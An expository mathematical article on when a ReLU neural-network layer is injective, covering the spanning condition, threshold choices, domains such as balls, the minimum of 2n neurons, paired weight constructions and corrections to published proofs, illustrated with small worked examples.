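# Whether a ReLU neural-network layer can be inverted: when its input can be recovered from its output

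## What a ReLU layer does and what it means to invert it

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A common type of layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a fixed vector and sets every negative number in the result to zero. The last step applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), called the *rectified linear unit*, to each number, and a layer that ends with this step is called a ReLU layer. Inverting a ReLU layer means working out its input from its output.

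A layer can sometimes be inverted even though ReLU returns zero for both −1 and −1,000, because a layer contains many neurons and one may preserve information that another loses. The smallest example has a single input number t and two neurons, which compute ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t). An input of 3 gives (3, 0), an input of −3 gives (0, 3), and subtracting the second output from the first always returns t. Xie (2026) points out in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* that the same construction works for an input list of any length.

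Researchers have wanted such inverses for different reasons. In *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024) are interested in interpretability, because an inverse lets a researcher trace a layer's output back to its input and diagnose what the network is doing. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021) are interested in generative models, which turn a short list of random numbers into an output such as an image. The task there is to find the list that produced a given image.

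### Weights, thresholds and a small example

Let the input x be a list of n numbers and let W be a matrix with m rows and n columns. Each row w_i holds the weights of one neuron. Neuron i computes the inner product ⟨x, w_i⟩, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, subtracts a number α_i, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the whole layer this reads

f(x) = ReLU(Wx − α),

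with ReLU acting on each entry separately. The number α_i is the neuron's *threshold*, and the neuron is *active* at x when ⟨x, w_i⟩ ≥ α_i. (A neuron exactly at its threshold counts as active, although its output is zero.)

Most software adds a *bias* b where this formula subtracts a threshold α, so b = −α. Lowering the threshold is the same as raising the bias, and it makes more neurons active. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2023) calls α itself the bias, which can confuse readers. It also states that larger bias values activate more neurons, which is true of b but false of α as the paper defines it.

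For example, a layer with two inputs and four neurons could have weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) and thresholds 0, 0, 1 and 0. Before ReLU, its neurons compute x_1, x_2, x_1 + x_2 − 1 and x_1 − x_2.

| Input x | Wx − α | Output f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 2, −1) | (1, 2, 2, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | (−1, −2, −4, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| (−2, −3) | (−2, −3, −6, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
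| (−2, −1) | (−2, −1, −4, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Anyone who knows the weights and thresholds can recover the input (1, 2) from the first output, because its first two entries are positive and therefore equal x_1 and x_2. The middle two rows of the table show a *collision*, which is when two different inputs have the same output. No method can determine from (0, 0, 0, 1) which of the two inputs produced it.

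A layer is *injective* on a set of inputs if no two different inputs in the set produce the same output. This set is called the *domain*, and any claim that a layer is injective must specify it.

Injectivity is a weaker condition than the everyday word "invertible" suggests. It requires only a function g with g(f(x)) = x for every x in the domain, and g can do anything with vectors that are not outputs of f. In the example layer, (1, 2, 5, 0) is not an output, because any output that starts with 1 and 2 has 2 as its third entry. Vectors with a negative entry are not outputs either. Puthawala and colleagues call this inverting a network on its range, the set of outputs that actually occur.

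A layer is not injective if even two inputs give the same output, but how much information a trained network loses is a matter of degree. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in nine image networks. They measured the share of the patches' variance that a linear decoder recovered. Among layers whose filters span more than one pixel, that share was close to 100% at the start of the network, and in seven of the nine networks it had dropped to between 10% and 40% by the last such layer. They name ReLU and narrow outputs among the causes. A stronger decoder would have recovered somewhat more.

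### Linear layers and frames

Without ReLU, the layer is linear and sends x to Wx. It has a collision when two different inputs x and y give Wx = Wy, which means W(x − y) = 0. Such a collision exists exactly when some nonzero vector d has an inner product of zero with every row of W.

A linear layer is injective exactly when its rows *span* the input space, meaning that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of rows. Let d be the difference between two inputs that give the same output, so its inner product with every row is zero. If the rows span the space, d is a weighted sum of rows, so its inner product with itself is also zero. Then d is zero and the two inputs are the same. If the rows don't span the space, some direction is orthogonal to all of them, and moving the input in that direction leaves the output unchanged. Spanning an n-dimensional input space takes at least n rows.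 Thresholds don't affect whether a linear layer is injective, since they shift every output by the same amount.

A set of vectors that spans the input space is a *frame*. Duffin and Schaeffer introduced frames in 1952 for a problem about Fourier series, as Casazza and Lynch (2015), in *A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications*, recount. The formal definition asks for two constants 0 < A ≤ B such that every x satisfies

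A‖x‖² ≤ ⟨x, w_1⟩² + … + ⟨x, w_m⟩² ≤ B‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. For lists of finite length this is the same as spanning. The sum of the rows' squared lengths always serves as B. If no positive A worked, there would be vectors of length 1 whose inner products with all the rows came ever closer to zero, and a limit of such vectors would be a vector of length 1 at right angles to every row, which spanning forbids.

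The constants also measure how well the rows capture the input. When A is small, changing the input in some direction barely changes the output. In the example, the squares of x_1, x_2, x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2 add up to 3‖x‖², so A = B = 3 and the four rows capture every direction equally well. The problems in the table therefore all come from ReLU.

### What ReLU erases

ReLU removes some of the inner products, and which ones it removes depends on the input, so Haider and colleagues treat it as an input-dependent erasure from a frame. If neuron i has a positive output, ⟨x, w_i⟩ equals that output plus α_i, but if its output is zero, we know only that ⟨x, w_i⟩ ≤ α_i, which holds for every x in a half-space.

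At the input (1, 2), three equations remain for two unknowns. At (−1, −2), only one equation remains, x_1 − x_2 = 1, and its solutions form a line. The three inequalities restrict these solutions to a ray, which still contains infinitely many inputs. At (−2, −1), no equations remain.

The boundaries ⟨x, w_i⟩ = α_i cut the input space into regions within which the same neurons stay active. In each region the layer is an *affine map*, a matrix multiplication followed by a constant shift. The matrix and shift use the rows of W and the thresholds for the active neurons, and zeros for the others. In the example, four lines cut the plane into ten regions. Around (1, 2) the layer is f(x) = (x_1, x_2, x_1 + x_2 − 1, 0). Around (−1, −2) it is f(x) = (0, 0, 0, x_1 − x_2), which does not change when both coordinates grow by the same small amount. The weight vectors of the active neurons span the plane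 in seven of the ten regions.

The argument about linear layers therefore applies within each region, with the active rows in place of all the rows. If fewer than n rows are active, there is always a direction in which nearby inputs give the same output. The *spanning condition* requires the active weight vectors to span the input space at every input in the domain. This prevents two inputs in the same region from giving the same output, and if the domain is the whole space or any other convex set, it also prevents this for inputs in different regions.

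Where the condition holds, the input can be recovered without training or search by taking the positive entries of the output, adding the thresholds back, and solving the resulting linear equations. *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (Freeman and Haider, 2025) contrasts this with phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements without their signs. In phase retrieval, the solver does not know which measurements share a sign, and reconstruction is harder.

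### Redundancy and the choice of domain

The example has m = 4 neurons for n = 2 input numbers, so its *redundancy*, the ratio q = m/n, is 2. (Xie writes α for this ratio, but it is unrelated to thresholds.) With spare inner products, a layer may still determine its input after ReLU erases some of them, but high redundancy doesn't guarantee this. Listing each row of a layer twice doubles its redundancy, yet any two inputs that gave the same output before still do.

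Thresholds matter as much. Lowering the first neuron's threshold in the example from 0 to −2 changes the output for (−1, −2) to (1, 0, 0, 1). We can then recover x_1 = 1 − 2 = −1, and from that x_2 = −2. The input (−2, −3) still gives (0, 0, 0, 1), so it no longer collides with (−1, −2). But (−3, −4) also gives (0, 0, 0, 1), and its collision with (−2, −3) is a problem only if such inputs reach the layer.

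Injectivity on the whole space of lists of n numbers is the strictest requirement, because a layer that is injective there is injective on every smaller set. Real inputs seldom range so widely, and engineers usually normalise data (rescale it to a standard size) before training a network on it. Haider and colleagues therefore studied the *ball* of radius r, which contains all inputs of length at most r.

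Many language models also normalise vectors inside the network with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its d entries. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes this as projection onto a sphere of radius √d, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 entries. A learned factor then rescales each coordinate, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the result always lies on an ellipsoid. All possible inputs to the next layer therefore lie within a single ball.

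A third domain arises when one ReLU layer feeds directly into another. The first layer never outputs a negative number, so the second needs to be injective only on the *non-negative part* of the ball, the inputs of length at most r with no negative coordinate. This requirement can be much weaker than injectivity on the whole space. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of a layer that only applies ReLU to its input, with the identity matrix as W and thresholds of zero. It copies positive inputs unchanged, with a redundancy of 1, but on the whole space it erases every negative coordinate. They caution that a normalisation step between the two layers can bring back negative numbers, in which case the condition for the whole space may apply again.

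### Leaky ReLU and noise

A designer can also avoid the problem by replacing ReLU with *leaky ReLU*, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero, so −5 becomes −0.05. Different numbers always give different results, so a layer with this activation is injective whenever its linear part is. *In-Place Activated BatchNorm for Memory-Optimized Training of DNNs* (2017) uses this property to save memory. The training program can recompute the values before the activation from those after it, so it doesn't need to store both. The slope of 0.01 used in the paper did not harm the trained models.

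But undoing the leak means dividing a negative entry by 0.01, which multiplies any error in it by 100. *Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training* (2019) shows that, for a slope of 1/s, inversion multiplies the total squared error by an average of (1 + s²)/2 if half the entries are negative and the errors are too small to flip any signs. For a slope of 0.01, that is about 5,000. Rounding errors from such inversions, together with those from inverting batch normalisation, made training unstable and reduced accuracy.

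With leaky ReLU, the question is therefore how noise affects recovery rather than whether the layer is injective. As the slope shrinks, the layer approaches an ordinary ReLU layer, and the values that ReLU would have set to zero become very small. Puthawala and colleagues show that if the active neurons alone determine the input everywhere, the leaky layer has a stability guarantee that does not depend on the slope, because the input can be recovered without those small values.

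Whether a ReLU layer can be inverted depends on how many neurons it has, how low their thresholds are and which inputs can occur. These factors can partly compensate for one another. For example, a layer too narrow to be injective on the whole space may still be injective on a ball if its thresholds are low enough. The required width and thresholds have to be calculated, and they differ between carefully chosen weights and weights drawn at random.

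Even when a layer f is injective, noise in its output can cause large errors in the recovered input, because two distant inputs may have outputs that differ only slightly. The layer's *lower Lipschitz constant* is the largest c for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ c‖x − y‖ for all pairs of inputs, and recovery can magnify an error by a factor of up to 1/c. *The Optimal Condition Number for ReLU Function* (Xia and Zhou, 2025) compares c with the upper Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Over the whole input space, the upper constant is at least √2 times the lower one, whatever the weights and thresholds. For a linear layer, the two constants can be equal, as they are for the four neurons in the example before ReLU.

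## Three neurons in the plane

A layer with two inputs and three neurons is small enough to work through by hand. It has collisions at some thresholds and none at others, and the reasons carry over to layers of any size. Its weight vectors are

w_1 = (0, 1), w_2 = (−√3/2, −1/2), w_3 = (√3/2, −1/2).

The three vectors each have length 1, and any two are 120° apart. Haider and colleagues used this layer as an example in 2023 and called the vectors the Mercedes-Benz frame, because they look like the carmaker's star. The domain is the unit disc, which contains all inputs of length at most 1. For now, all three neurons have the same threshold t.

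Let s_1, s_2 and s_3 be the inner products of an input x with the three weight vectors. The weight vectors add up to zero, so s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0 for every input. Also, s_1² + s_2² + s_3² = 3‖x‖²/2, so the vectors are a frame with A = B = 3/2. The layer would therefore be injective without ReLU.

### Lowering the thresholds

At t = 0, each neuron is active on the half of the disc that its weight vector points into. The edges of these half-discs divide the disc into six 60° wedges, and the number of active neurons alternates between one and two from one wedge to the next. In the wedge centred on w_1, only neuron 1 is active and the output is (x_2, 0, 0), so any two inputs in this wedge with the same x_2 have the same output. The two such inputs that are furthest apart are (1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, √3/2), whose common output is (0.866, 0, 0).

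Puthawala and colleagues illustrate non-injective layers with a similar picture. Their layer also maps the plane to three neurons. It flattens three wedges of the plane onto the three coordinate axes of the output space and is injective inside each of the other three wedges.

Lowering the common threshold to −0.4 removes most of the collisions. The region in which only neuron 1 is active is still a 60° wedge, but its tip moves from the origin to (0, 0.8), so most of the wedge lies outside the disc. The same happens around w_2 and w_3. Together, the three one-neuron regions shrink from half of the disc to about 2% of it. Some collisions remain in these regions. For example, (0.05, 0.95) and (−0.05, 0.95) both give (1.35, 0, 0).

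When the threshold t is zero or less, the tip of this wedge is at (0, −2t). At t = −1/2, the tip is at w_1, on the edge of the disc, and the rest of the wedge is outside the disc. The table shows the two colliding pairs at all three thresholds.

| Input | Output at t = 0 | Output at t = −0.4 | Output at t = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, √3/2) | (0.866, 0, 0) | (1.266, 0, 0.4) | (1.366, 0, 0.5) |
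| (−1/2, √3/2) | (0.866, 0, 0) | (1.266, 0.4, 0) | (1.366, 0.5, 0) |
| (0.05, 0.95) | (0.95, 0, 0) | (1.35, 0, 0) | (1.45, 0, 0.068) |
| (−0.05, 0.95) | (0.95, 0, 0) | (1.35, 0, 0) | (1.45, 0.068, 0) |

At t = −1/2, there are no collisions in the disc. If two neurons, say 2 and 3, both output zero, then s_2 and s_3 are at most −1/2. The three inner products add up to zero, so s_1 is at least 1. But s_1 can't exceed the length of the input, because w_1 has length 1, and the input's length is at most 1. So s_1 = 1, and the input is w_1, with the output (1.5, 0, 0). By symmetry, w_2 and w_3 are the only other inputs whose output has a single positive entry. Every other output has at least two positive entries, which determine two of the inner products and therefore the input.

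For example, suppose the output is (0, 0.54, 1.06). Adding the threshold of −1/2 back to the positive entries gives s_2 = 0.04 and s_3 = 0.56, so s_1 = −0.6. The second coordinate of the input equals s_1, and the first is (s_3 − s_2)/√3, so the input was (0.3, −0.6).

### Why the thresholds can't be higher

No common threshold above −1/2 works. At the input w_1, the inner products with w_2 and w_3 are both exactly −1/2, so any higher threshold makes neurons 2 and 3 inactive there and at all nearby inputs. A small step perpendicular to w_1 then leaves the output unchanged. At t = −0.49, for instance, the inputs (0.005, 0.99) and (−0.005, 0.99) both give the output (1.48, 0, 0).

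Restricting the inputs to the edge of the disc, as a normalisation step might, would not permit a higher threshold either. Two points on the circle at equal small angles on either side of w_1 have the same inner product with w_1, and neurons 2 and 3 are inactive at both, so the layer gives the same output for both points.

The third neuron allows a threshold as high as −1/2. With only w_1 and w_2, both neurons would have to be active at every input, since one vector can't span the plane. The input −w_1 has an inner product of −1 with w_1, so neuron 1 would need a threshold of −1, and so would neuron 2.

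If the thresholds may differ, one neuron can have a higher threshold if the others have lower ones. With thresholds (−0.8, −0.8, −0.12), at least two neurons are still active at every input in the disc. With (−1, −1, 5), neuron 3 is never active, but the other two always are, and they determine the input on their own. No single best choice combines these advantages. Taking the higher entry from each of (−1/2, −1/2, −1/2) and (−0.8, −0.8, −0.12) gives (−1/2, −1/2, −0.12), which leaves only neuron 2 active at the input (−0.8, −0.6). Haider and colleagues note that, in general, no unique maximal set of thresholds exists.

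No choice of thresholds makes the layer invertible on the whole plane. Far enough out in the direction of w_1, the inner products with w_2 and w_3 fall below any thresholds, so only the first neuron is active. Even with all thresholds at −100, the inputs (1, 300) and (−1, 300) both give (400, 0, 0). Other weight vectors would not help, because a layer that is invertible on all inputs needs at least 2n neurons, which is four in the plane.

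### The spanning condition and its proof

Any two of the three weight vectors span the plane, so the spanning condition requires only that at least two neurons be active at every input. This holds throughout the disc at t = −1/2 and fails somewhere in it at any higher common threshold. Xie also reduces the condition to counting active neurons for random layers, where any n weight vectors span the input space with probability one.

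**A ReLU layer of any size is injective on a convex domain with an interior exactly when the spanning condition holds at every input in the domain.** A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. It has an interior if it contains a ball around at least one of its points. The whole space, a ball and the non-negative part of a ball all qualify.

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun gave an early version of the condition in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations* (2013). They considered which neurons can be strictly above their thresholds while all the others are strictly below. Puthawala and colleagues found that this criterion does not always match injectivity, and they proved a corrected condition for the whole space with thresholds of zero. They say a matrix that satisfies it has a *directed spanning set* at every input. Haider and colleagues extended the result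 to other thresholds and domains, and call weight vectors that satisfy the condition *α-rectifying*.

A neuron exactly at its threshold counts as active. At t = −1/2, the input w_1 gives the output (1.5, 0, 0), with neurons 2 and 3 exactly at their thresholds. If only neurons with a positive output counted as active, the condition would fail at w_1, even though the layer is injective on the disc.

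**If the condition holds, there are no collisions.** Suppose that two inputs x and y in a convex domain have the same output, and let z = (x + y)/2 be their midpoint, which is also in the domain. Take any neuron i that is active at z. Its inner product with z is the average of its inner products with x and y, so

½⟨x, w_i⟩ + ½⟨y, w_i⟩ ≥ α_i.

If neuron i has a positive output at x, it has the same output at y, so ⟨x, w_i⟩ and ⟨y, w_i⟩ both equal that output plus α_i. If its output is zero at x and y, neither inner product exceeds α_i, but their average is at least α_i, so both equal α_i. In either case ⟨x − y, w_i⟩ = 0.

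This holds for every neuron that is active at the midpoint. By assumption, the weight vectors of those neurons span the input space, so only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them. Therefore x = y.

This argument needs the condition to hold at the midpoint as well as at the two inputs, as the first colliding pair shows. At t = 0, neurons 1 and 3 are active at (1/2, √3/2), and neurons 1 and 2 are active at (−1/2, √3/2). The condition holds at both inputs, yet they collide. It fails at their midpoint (0, √3/2), where only neuron 1 is active.

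**If the condition fails, there is a collision.** Suppose first that it fails at a point x in the interior of the domain. Then some nonzero vector d is at right angles to the weight vectors of all the neurons active at x. Moving from x to x + εd, for a small positive number ε, leaves the inner products of those neurons unchanged. Each inactive neuron lies below its threshold by some positive amount, and it stays below if

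ε|⟨d, w_i⟩| < α_i − ⟨x, w_i⟩.

Because there are finitely many neurons, some ε satisfies all these inequalities and is small enough to keep x + εd in the domain. The layer then maps x and x + εd to the same output.

In the three-neuron layer at t = −0.4, the input x = (0, 0.95) activates only neuron 1, so d can be the horizontal vector (1, 0). Neurons 2 and 3 are both 0.075 below their thresholds, and a horizontal step of length ε changes their inner products by 0.866ε. Any step shorter than about 0.087 to the left or right therefore leaves the output at (1.35, 0, 0). The two colliding inputs in the table lie 0.05 to the left and right of x.

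If x is on the boundary of the domain, a step along d might leave the domain. We can then replace x with a point a very short distance away, towards some interior point. If the distance is short enough, neurons that were inactive at x are still inactive at the new point, so no new weight vectors become available and the condition still fails. On a convex domain, the new point lies in the interior, so the previous argument applies to it.

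Haider and colleagues prove this direction for domains that are open or strictly convex. An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, and a strictly convex set has no straight segments in its boundary. The proof also works for any convex set with an interior, because it only requires that a segment from a boundary point to an interior point lie in the interior except for the boundary point itself. This direction therefore holds for the non-negative part of a ball, which is neither open nor strictly convex, although Haider and colleagues say that only the first direction holds there.

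The zero input has an inner product of zero with every weight vector, so a neuron is active there only if its threshold is zero or negative. If a convex domain with an interior contains the zero input, an injective layer therefore needs at least n neurons with such thresholds.

### Domains of other shapes

On a domain that is not convex, the spanning condition can hold everywhere without making the layer injective. An example is the three-neuron layer at t = 0 on the three wedges of the disc in which two neurons are active, including their edges. The condition holds at every point of this domain, but (1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, √3/2), which lie on the edges of two different wedges, both give the output (0.866, 0, 0). The proof fails here because the midpoint of these two points is outside the domain. Haider and colleagues use this pair to show that their theorem needs an assumption about the domain's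 shape.

In this example, collisions occur only on the edges of the wedges. Inside a wedge, the two active neurons have positive outputs, which determine the input. Removing the edges from the domain therefore makes the layer injective, even though the domain is still not convex. More generally, a layer is injective on any open domain where the condition holds. The proof can use a point on the segment very close to x instead of the midpoint, because an open domain always contains such a point.

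If the spanning condition holds with the original thresholds, lowering every threshold slightly also works, on a domain of any shape. Each neuron that was active then has a positive output, which determines its inner product with the input. In the example, lowering the thresholds from 0 to −0.1 changes the two outputs to (0.966, 0, 0.1) and (0.966, 0.1, 0). This removes every collision within each of the three wedges, but not collisions between different wedges.

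If the condition holds on a convex set, the layer is injective on every subset of that set, whatever the subset's shape. For example, at t = −1/2 the three-neuron layer is injective on the whole disc, so it is also injective on the bounding circle, on a ring inside the disc, and on any data set in the disc. One can therefore show that a layer has no collisions on a particular data set by finding a convex set that contains the data and checking that the condition holds there.

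A layer can fail the check and still be injective on the data. At t = 0, the three-neuron layer is injective on the vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), although only neuron 1 is active there except at the origin. The output on the segment is (x_2, 0, 0), and only x_2 varies. The segment is convex but has no interior, so every sideways step that would produce a collision leaves it. Real data may also vary in fewer directions than the input space has dimensions, and a layer can then be injective on the data without satisfying the spanning condition.

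### Larger and smaller discs

The thresholds for a ball of radius r are r times those for the unit ball. If the spanning condition holds on a domain with thresholds α_i, it holds on the domain scaled by r with thresholds rα_i, because ⟨rx, w_i⟩ ≥ rα_i is ⟨x, w_i⟩ ≥ α_i multiplied by r. The three-neuron layer therefore needs a common threshold of −5 or lower on a disc of radius 10, and −0.05 or lower on a disc of radius 0.1.

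Haider and colleagues state this rule correctly in a lemma on scaling, but a later result in the same paper multiplies the thresholds by 1/r instead, as does the section on estimating thresholds in their 2023 paper. The factor 1/r can't be right, because it would allow a common threshold of −0.05 on the disc of radius 10, where the inputs (1, 9) and (−1, 9) both give the output (9.05, 0, 0).

An engineer can use the rule to fit the thresholds to the data or to scale the data to fit fixed thresholds. For example, a three-neuron layer with a common threshold of −0.1 is injective on a disc of radius 0.2 around the origin, but not on any larger one. Rescaling the data doesn't help if the thresholds are zero, because multiplying them by r leaves them at zero. Every disc around the origin then contains a scaled copy of the colliding pair (±1/2, √3/2). A layer with zero thresholds is injective on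 a ball around the origin only if it is injective on the whole space.

If a weight vector does not have length 1, we can divide it and its threshold by its length without changing which inputs activate the neuron. For example, w_1 = (0, 2) with threshold −1 gives a neuron that is active on the same inputs as w_1 = (0, 1) with threshold −1/2.

The weight vectors also don't have to form an exact triangle. If each moves by less than some distance δ, its inner product with any input in the unit disc changes by less than δ, so lowering the thresholds by δ keeps every previously active neuron active. Haider and colleagues prove a general form of this, in which the thresholds fall by δ times the length of the longest input. The weight vectors of the neurons active at each input must also still span the plane. Moving the original three vectors by less than 0.01 preserves this, because it can't make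 any two of them parallel. The moved vectors therefore satisfy the spanning condition on the unit disc at a common threshold of −0.51.

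## A layer that must work for every input

Image generators like those Puthawala and colleagues study draw their inputs from a normal distribution. These inputs have no maximum length, so no ball contains all of them. The safe requirement is therefore that the first layer be injective on the whole input space. This takes more neurons than injectivity on a ball, and if the layer has only the minimum number, its weight vectors must also have a specific arrangement.

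### At least two neurons per input coordinate

**A ReLU layer that is injective on the whole space has at least 2n neurons.** To see why, we can ignore neurons whose weights are all zero, because they add nothing to a span. We then choose an input x that is not at right angles to any remaining weight vector, which is true of almost every x, and compare the inputs tx and −tx for a large number t. Their inner products with w_i are t⟨x, w_i⟩ and −t⟨x, w_i⟩. Once t is larger than |α_i|/|⟨x, w_i⟩| for every neuron, the thresholds α_i no longer affect which neurons are active. The neurons with ⟨x, w_i⟩ > 0 are active at tx and inactive at −tx, and the rest are active at −tx and inactive at tx.

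So no neuron is active at both tx and −tx. The spanning condition requires the active weight vectors to span the input space at each of these inputs, which takes at least n neurons per input. The layer therefore has at least 2n neurons.

This is why no choice of thresholds makes the three-neuron layer injective on the whole plane. However the three neurons split between tx and −tx, one of those points has at most one active neuron.

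Bruna and colleagues noted the minimum of 2n neurons for layers with zero thresholds, and Haider and colleagues extended it to all thresholds with the argument above. The printed proof by Haider and colleagues leaves out the absolute values in the bound on t. This makes the bound too small for some neurons with negative thresholds, because they stay active for some distance past the origin. Restoring the absolute values fixes the proof.

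The same idea gives a stronger result. If a layer satisfies the spanning condition on the whole space with some choice of thresholds, it also does so with all thresholds set to zero, however many neurons it has. Far enough out in the direction of any input x, every neuron with ⟨x, w_i⟩ < 0 is inactive, so the neurons that remain active all have ⟨x, w_i⟩ ≥ 0. Those neurons would also be active at x if all thresholds were zero, so the condition would hold there too. Lower thresholds made three neurons sufficient on the disc, but on the whole space they cannot help weights that fail the condition with zero thresholds.

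### A layer that reaches the minimum

The construction (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) from the first section reaches the minimum of 2n, with two neurons for each input coordinate.

Puthawala and colleagues give a more general form. Let B be an n × n matrix whose rows b_1, …, b_n span the input space, and let D be a diagonal matrix with positive entries d_1, …, d_n. The weight matrix consists of the rows of B followed by the rows of −DB. For each row b_i, it therefore also contains the row −d_i b_i, which points in the opposite direction and may have a different length.

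With zero thresholds, at least one neuron of each pair is active at every input, because ⟨x, b_i⟩ is either at least zero or at most zero. The active weight vectors therefore include a nonzero multiple of every b_i, and they span the space. To recover the input, let y_i be the output of the neuron with weights b_i and z_i the output of its partner. Then

⟨x, b_i⟩ = y_i − z_i/d_i,

and the n inner products determine x through n linear equations.

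For example, let B have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), with d_1 = 2 and d_2 = 1/2. The partners are (−2, 0) and (−1/2, −1/2). The input (3, −5) gives the output (3, 0, 0, 1). The first pair gives ⟨x, b_1⟩ = 3 − 0/2 = 3, which is x_1. The second gives ⟨x, b_2⟩ = 0 − 1/(1/2) = −2, which is x_1 + x_2, so x_2 = −2 − 3 = −5.

Such a layer stays injective if neurons with any weights are added, because the pairs still determine the input. A designer can therefore build an injective layer of any width from 2n upwards. However, ReLU makes recovery slightly less stable. Freeman and Haider show that when a layer consists of a frame and its negatives, its lower Lipschitz constant is smaller by a factor of √2 than that of the frame without ReLU.

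### Why 2n neurons are not enough by themselves

Puthawala and colleagues also prove that **if a layer with 2n neurons and zero thresholds is injective on the whole space, its weight vectors form n opposite pairs**. They prove it by rotating a hyperplane, and the proof here uses the same idea.

Suppose the layer has at least two inputs and a weight vector w with no other weight vector pointing the opposite way. No weight vector is zero, because the remaining 2n − 1 would be too few. Choose a nonzero input x that is perpendicular to w but not to any weight vector outside the line through w.

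Moving from x a very short distance in the direction −w makes the neuron with weights w inactive, along with any other neuron whose weight vector points the same way. The neurons active at the new point are exactly those with ⟨x, w_i⟩ > 0, so there must be at least n of them. After the same move from −x, the active neurons are those with ⟨x, w_i⟩ < 0, and there must be at least n of these too. Together with the neuron with weights w, that makes at least 2n + 1 neurons, but the layer has only 2n.

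So for every weight vector, another points the opposite way. The 2n weight vectors therefore lie on at most n lines through the origin. Because they span n dimensions, they must lie on exactly n lines, with one opposite pair on each. Taking one vector from each line gives the rows of B.

If a layer is injective with some thresholds, it is also injective with the same weights and zero thresholds, so the weights must have this form whatever the thresholds are. The four-neuron example from the first section, with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), has the minimum number of neurons for the plane but no opposite pairs, so no thresholds can make it injective on the whole plane.

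A small error in a pair can also make the layer impossible to invert. Take the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which form two pairs, and change the last one to (0.01, −1). With zero thresholds, the inputs (−1, −0.005) and (−1, −0.002) both give (0, 0, 1, 0). Lowering all the thresholds to −0.01 separates these two inputs, but (−1000, −5) and (−1000, −2) still both give (0, 0, 1000.01, 0). Slightly lower thresholds can make up for a small error in the weights on a disc but not on the whole plane, so anyone who trains a layer of this width to work for every input has to build the pairing into it.

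Wider layers don't need pairs. Five unit weight vectors spaced 72° apart in the plane form an injective layer with zero thresholds, because at least two neurons are active at every input and no two vectors are parallel. The layer stays injective if each vector turns by any angle less than 18°.

If any n of the weight vectors span n-dimensional space, an injective layer needs at least 3n − 1 neurons. In the plane that minimum is five, and five neurons can be enough. To prove the bound for a layer of m neurons, choose n − 1 of the weight vectors and a nonzero input x at right angles to all of them. The other m − n + 1 weight vectors have nonzero inner products with x, so each of their neurons is active at either x or −x, but not both. At one of these two inputs, then, at most half of those neurons are active. A small enough move from that input can make the n − 1 chosen neurons inactive without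 activating any others. At least n neurons must still be active for the layer to be injective, so (m − n + 1)/2 ≥ n, which gives m ≥ 3n − 1. Layers with independent random weights need more neurons. For Gaussian weights in high dimensions, Xie proves that the requirement is between four and seven neurons per input coordinate.

### Layers with biases

Most trained layers have nonzero biases. To test whether such a layer is injective, Puthawala and colleagues delete every neuron with a negative bias, set the remaining biases to zero, and test the reduced layer instead. They state that the original layer is injective exactly when the reduced one is.

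One half of this is correct. **If the neurons with b_i ≥ 0 form an injective layer when their biases are set to zero, the full layer is injective too.** Each of these neurons is active wherever it would be with zero bias, so the weight vectors of the active ones span the input space at every input. Restoring the neurons with negative biases can only add to these vectors.

The other half is false, as a layer with one input and two neurons shows:

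f(x) = (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(−x − 1)).

Subtracting the second output from the first always gives x + 1, so the layer is injective on the whole real line. Only the first neuron has a non-negative bias. With that bias set to zero, it computes ReLU(x), which returns zero for every negative input, so the shortcut would wrongly classify the layer as non-injective.

The mistake in the proof concerns inputs close to zero. Puthawala and colleagues start from two inputs that give the same output in the reduced layer and shrink them towards the origin, where the neurons with negative biases are inactive. But a neuron with a positive bias is active near the origin, even for inputs that would leave it inactive if its bias were zero, so its output can differ between the two inputs.

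For paired weights, the requirement is d_i α + α′ ≤ 0, where α is the threshold of the neuron with weights b_i and α′ is the threshold of its partner, with weights −d_i b_i. The first neuron is active when ⟨x, b_i⟩ ≥ α, and the second when ⟨x, b_i⟩ ≤ −α′/d_i. At least one is active at every input exactly when α ≤ −α′/d_i, which is equivalent to the requirement. One threshold may be positive if the other is low enough. In the layer above, the thresholds are −1 and 1, so their sum is exactly zero. If both were 1, every input between −1 and 1 would give the output (0, 0).

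### Getting the criterion right, and checking it

Bruna and colleagues gave an early version of the spanning condition. They call a set of neurons *admissible* if some input puts every neuron in the set strictly above its threshold and all the others strictly below. For each admissible set, they compute how well its weight vectors capture an input, and they state that the layer is injective if and only if the smallest of these values is positive.

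As written, however, their formula covers only inputs in the span of the set's own weight vectors. Any collection of vectors captures the inputs in its own span, so a layer can pass this test without being injective. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of three neurons with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and zero thresholds. At the input (1, −1), only the first neuron is active. Its span contains only the horizontal direction, which it captures, so it passes. Yet the layer is not injective, since (0, −1) and (0, −2) both give (0, 0, 0).

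The strict inequalities cause a different problem when a neuron has zero weights and a zero threshold. Such a neuron is always exactly at its threshold, so a layer that contains one has no admissible sets. Adding one to an injective layer only appends a zero to every output, so the layer stays injective, but the formula then has nothing to minimise over.

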